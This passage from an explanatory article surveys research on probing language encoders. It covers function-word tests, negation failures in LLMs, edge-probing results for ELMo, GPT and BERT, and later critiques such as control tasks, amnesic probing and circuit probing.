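| Comparatives | 100 → 89 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.32 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.55 | 0.49 → 0.74 |
| All examples | 3,710 → 3,544 | 0.44 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.59 → 0.69 |

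The original scores look like the result of a mistake. Guessing among three labels would give about 0.33, but every encoder except BERT scored between 0.18 and 0.25 on quantifiers. Removing bad items can't alone explain the later rise. The random encoder had about 85 right answers out of 448, and even if all of them survived the cut to 323, its score would be only 0.26 (own arithmetic). The researchers must also have changed labels or predictions. The page for Kim and colleagues' paper in the Anthology, the field's online library, lists two versions without giving a reason for the second, and the abstract there still names CCG as the winner. Kim's publication list doesn't mention the revision.

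CCG led the average by one point before the revision and trailed by two afterwards, so neither version gives strong evidence about the overall winner. The revision did more to undermine the claim, made in the original's introduction, that training on images helps with spatial words. The image-caption encoder beat the random one on those words by 0.37 to 0.29 in the original, but loses by 0.40 to 0.54 in the revision. In both versions, CCG succeeded on sentence boundaries and scored well on articles and wh-words, with about one eight-hundredth as many training sentences as the language model. That is a better argument for teaching grammar directly than its one-point lead in the original average.

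### Function words in later models

Later researchers have concentrated on negation, which remained difficult for models much larger than BERT. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes several of these studies. In one from 2023, Truong and colleagues ran GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks and found that the models often missed the negation altogether. Larger models did no better, or even worse, unless they had been fine-tuned on instructions. This fits the workshop's result that the NLI encoder improved on "not" but the language model didn't. Training only to predict text may not be enough to make a model attend to one short word that reverses an answer. The 2026 paper's own experiments show very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as the word "not".

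The problem persists in recent models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked open and closed models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not", which in this example is "Madrid". People rarely ask such questions, so the figures don't show how often negation causes errors in ordinary use. The researchers also examined the models' internal workings, which the workshop's tests could not do. They found attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that move information between words) and individual neurons that together carry out negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting a preferred alternative from the same category, such as "Paris". A model can therefore detect the "not" and still fail because the suppression is too weak. A training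 objective that requires a larger shift when the model was more confident in its original answer reduced the failures.

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, reversed the workshop's question and asked what function words do for a model learning grammar. They examined texts in 186 languages and found that in all of them function words are few but frequent, appear in predictable grammatical surroundings, and tend to stand at the edges of phrases. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on versions of English Wikipedia that each broke one of these three properties. To test whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, they used sentences altered in the same way as the training text.

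The models chose correctly 72.7% of the time with normal English and 60.7% of the time without any function words. Moving function words away from the edges of phrases lowered accuracy by 3 points, as did replacing each one with ten invented variants. Reducing 116 function words to five lowered it by about 2 points. Shuffling which function word appeared where, without changing their positions, lowered it by almost 6. The link between a particular function word and a particular structure therefore seems to matter more than frequency or position. CCG categories also specify this link ("the" takes a noun and forms a noun phrase), which may be why the CCG encoder learned so much from so few sentences.

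Yang and colleagues also removed function words from the test sentences after training. The models trained on normal English lost the most accuracy, so they relied on these words when judging grammar. This is evidence more about grammar than about meaning, because a model can use "the" to find the start of a noun phrase without representing the difference between "the duck" and "a duck". Similarly, in the workshop's tests, language modeling helped models judge whether a sentence sounded natural much more than it helped them judge what followed from it.

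## Finding grammatical structure inside encoders

GLUE and the function-word tests evaluated encoders by their answers about whole sentences or pairs of sentences. Tenney and colleagues introduced edge probing to examine the vectors of individual words and phrases instead. They wanted to know how much information an encoder adds to these vectors by processing the rest of the sentence, and whether that information is mostly about grammar or meaning.

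### Edge probing step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether an encoder represents "strawberry ice cream" as the thing eaten in "I eat strawberry ice cream".

1. The frozen encoder turns the five words into five vectors.
2. The researcher marks two spans, "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". The probe gets only the vectors inside them, so it never receives the one for "I".
3. The probe shrinks each vector to 256 numbers. It has a separate learned projection for each span, because the useful information about a verb may differ from the useful information about its object.
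4. It combines the vectors of each span into one, *r* = Σ *a*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is the shrunken vector of word *i* and the learned weights *a*ᵢ add up to 1.
5. It joins the two span vectors and feeds them to a small two-layer neural network, which gives every possible label its own probability. The correct label here is ARG1, the role of the thing acted on.

The name "edge probing" comes from treating a grammatical analysis as a graph in which each labeled edge connects two spans, though some tasks need only one. The researcher supplies the spans, so the probe doesn't have to find the phrases, and its scores aren't comparable with a full parser's.

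Besides ELMo and BERT, the team tested CoVe, which is the encoder half of an English–German translation network, and OpenAI's GPT, a 12-layer Transformer trained on books to predict the next word. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the probe found. The "words only" column gives scores for ELMo's word layer, which has no access to context.

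| Task | Example of a correct answer | Words only | CoVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 90.4 | 94.0 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.1 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" is the subject in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 80.4 | 83.6 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | "Disney" is an organization | 92.0 | 90.3 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 96.5 |
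| Semantic roles | Mary is the pusher in "Mary pushed John" | 74.1 | 80.4 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | "Disney" and "it" are the same thing | 75.3 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles, set 1 | Mary was aware of pushing John | 80.1 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, set 2 | (same task, other texts) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | "they" means the characters, not the audiences | 54.3 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 61.4 |
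| Relations | Water pressure caused the burst | 55.7 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| Average | | 75.4 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 87.3 |

Most of CoVe's deficit comes from its word vectors, so its low average adds less to the evidence against translation as a pretraining task than it seems to. The word vectors alone score 69.1, 6.3 points below ELMo's, and CoVe gains almost as much from context as ELMo does (9.0 points against 9.1). A lower starting point leaves more room to improve, though, so the similar gains don't make the two models equal.

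GPT matches ELMo only when the probe can use a weighted mix of all of GPT's layers. With only the top layer and the word vectors, GPT averages 83.2. In the first version of the study, the team hadn't tried mixing GPT's layers and concluded that ELMo was better overall.

### Grammar and meaning

The words-only baseline is important because a probe can predict many labels without context. For example, it can learn from the word "Disney" alone that the label is usually "organization". Only the gain over this baseline can be credited to the encoder's use of the sentence.

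That gain was largest on grammar. ELMo closed 69% of the gap between the words-only score and a perfect score on dependencies, and 66% on parts of speech. It closed 35% on OntoNotes coreference, 24% and 6% on the two proto-role sets, and none on Winograd coreference (own calculations from the published scores). The comparison within semantic roles is more convincing because it uses the same sentences and similar baselines. ELMo gained 19.0 points on core roles, such as who pushed whom, which depend closely on syntax, and 8.8 points on roles such as purpose and cause.

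ELMo's 22.1-point gain on relations seems to be an exception, since the task is supposed to require semantic reasoning, but a word like "caused" is often enough to identify the relation. When the team added an unordered list of the sentence's words to the baseline, the improved baseline captured more than 70% of the possible gain.

BERT fits this pattern less well. The team's conclusion uses coreference as its example of a semantic task that benefits less from context, which is true of ELMo. But the 24-layer BERT gained 15.7 points over its own word vectors on OntoNotes coreference, slightly more than the 15.2 it gained on dependencies. The team added BERT after submitting the original paper. With BERT included, the claim that encoders are weak on meaning rests mainly on the proto-roles and the Winograd sentences. Those datasets are small, with about 1,000 to 3,800 training examples compared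 with 116,000 for parts of speech, so the probe may have had too little data to learn from. BERT's score of 61.4 on Winograd also has a margin of error of about 6 points.

### How much the other baselines explain

A randomized ELMo keeps the pretrained word layer but has random weights above it. It did better than the word layer alone, but the learned weights still accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement over that layer. Pretraining helped much more clearly here than in the workshop's GLUE comparison, probably because an edge probe can do less than the GLUE task models to make up for a poor encoder.

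The last baseline gives the probe a narrow window of neighboring words. With one word on each side, it closed 72% of the average gap between the words-only baseline and full ELMo, and with two it closed 79%. On constituents, the wider window matched full ELMo, which makes sense because a "the" just before a phrase or a "to" at its start reveals a lot about what kind of phrase it is. Most of the grammatical information that ELMo adds is therefore available from a few nearby words. The window closed less of the gap on coreference, proto-roles and the non-core roles, so ELMo's smaller gains there come largely from more distant words.

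ELMo encodes some grammatical information over long distances. Its score on dependencies was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the scores of the window and the randomized encoder fell much faster with distance.

### BERT layer by layer

Mixing layers had improved the scores, which raised the question of what each layer contributes. Older language programs often worked as a pipeline in which one component tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones labeled entities, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that these kinds of information appear in roughly the same order across BERT's layers.

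They had two measures. For the first, they trained a probe on a weighted mix of all the layers and calculated the average layer number, using the learned weights. For the second, they trained a series of probes, starting with the word layer and adding one layer at a time. If Δₗ is the improvement from adding layer *l*, the "expected layer" of a task in the 24-layer BERT is

(1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + 24·Δ₂₄) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₄).

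A low value means that the early layers are nearly enough for the task.

Individual sentences didn't always follow the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes' prediction of Toronto's semantic role settled by layer 2 or 3, but their prediction of its entity type changed from a place to an organization (the team) only between layers 3 and 7. Tenney, Das and Pavlick took this as a sign that BERT can revise a low-level decision using higher-level information.

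De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. Within part-of-speech tagging, the layers differed by type of word, which a single average layer for the whole task doesn't show. Probes could recognize nouns in early layers and verbs in later ones, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to tell apart in the upper layers.

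Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, made a more serious objection. They found that the expected layer correlates strongly with the pipeline order (0.93), but the average from the mixing weights hardly does (0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks). They also argued that the expected layer is misleading. For every task, the biggest improvement comes within the first four layers. Semantic tasks get a higher average because the rest of their improvement is spread more evenly over the network. If a task improved equally at all 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5 (own calculation), even though nothing special happens at layer 12 or 13. They called the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive".

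They haven't shown that the order is wrong, because they had to read the order of the improvements from unlabeled charts, and their new experiments used other tasks and the 12-layer BERT. But their explanation fits the same data. It seems safer to say that BERT's early layers are nearly enough for simple grammatical labels, and that semantic tasks use more of the network, than to say that BERT runs a pipeline.

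### What a successful probe proves

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word a random tag, so that "duck" might always be number 7, and trained the probe to predict these tags. No encoder can have learned the tags in advance, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. The probe's "selectivity" is the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task.

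On ELMo's vectors, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of parts of speech and 71.2% of the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so it learned the random tags nearly as well as the parts of speech. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second had higher selectivity, which makes ranking layers by accuracy alone look less reliable.

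Edge probes are among the more flexible probes, so this concern applies to the workshop's results. The baselines partly address it, because a probe that only memorizes words should do about as well on the word layer as on the full encoder, and the reported gains are the differences between the two. But if the encoder had only copied neighboring words into the vector, a flexible probe could still learn to infer the label from them, and the window baseline suggests that those words would often be enough.

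Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that control tasks are unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in a control task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, preferred to measure how much information it takes to transmit both the probe and the labels, which penalizes a probe that has to learn most of the task itself. Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy.

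A selective probe can still find information that the model never uses. To find out if the model uses it, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on from BERT's vectors, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. They then used the altered vectors to generate BERT's word predictions.

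Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. BERT therefore does use parts of speech. For the beginnings of phrases, a probe was right 85% of the time, but removing the information from the last layer didn't hurt BERT at all. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the damage. (The result for dependencies says little, because the method removed so many directions that random removal was almost as destructive.)

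Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions of function words most. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one case it replaced "and" with "rotate". Elazar and colleagues also removed the information from one layer at a time. When no words were hidden, removing it did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, although a probe could read parts of speech from every layer. This is a further reason to doubt the pipeline, at least as an account of where BERT uses each kind of information.

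### Pavlick's later work

Pavlick has since worked on this problem herself. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) says earlier research had shown that probing "oftentimes mischaracterizes the underlying computations performed by the model", and cites the edge probing study as an example of the standard method.

In one experiment, they trained a small Transformer on arithmetic problems with three input numbers, one of which had no effect on the answer. A linear probe found only the two relevant numbers in the network, but a nonlinear probe found all three. Edge probing also uses a nonlinear probe, so it could be finding information that the model doesn't use, although a toy arithmetic network is very different from BERT.

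Lepori and colleagues proposed "circuit probing" instead. It searches one part of the network for a small set of weights whose output separates the values of a quantity, such as singular and plural subjects. The researchers then switch those weights off. In the arithmetic network, switching off the weights for a quantity that two tasks shared ruined performance on both. Switching off the weights for a quantity that only one task needed ruined performance on that task but left the other partly working. They also used the method to find weights that GPT-2 uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. This interpretation depends on the weights doing nothing else, which the researchers admit is unlikely to be completely true.

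Later evidence also weakens the case for relying on probes alone. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared how well probes recovered grammatical trees from language models with how well the same models distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It found "no convincing predictive power" in the probe scores.

Some newer studies combine probes with interventions. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) compares its probes with an untrained baseline, as the workshop did, and then shifts the model's internal vectors along the directions the probes found. In the middle layers, shifting them one way reliably made the correct word more likely, and the other way made it less likely.
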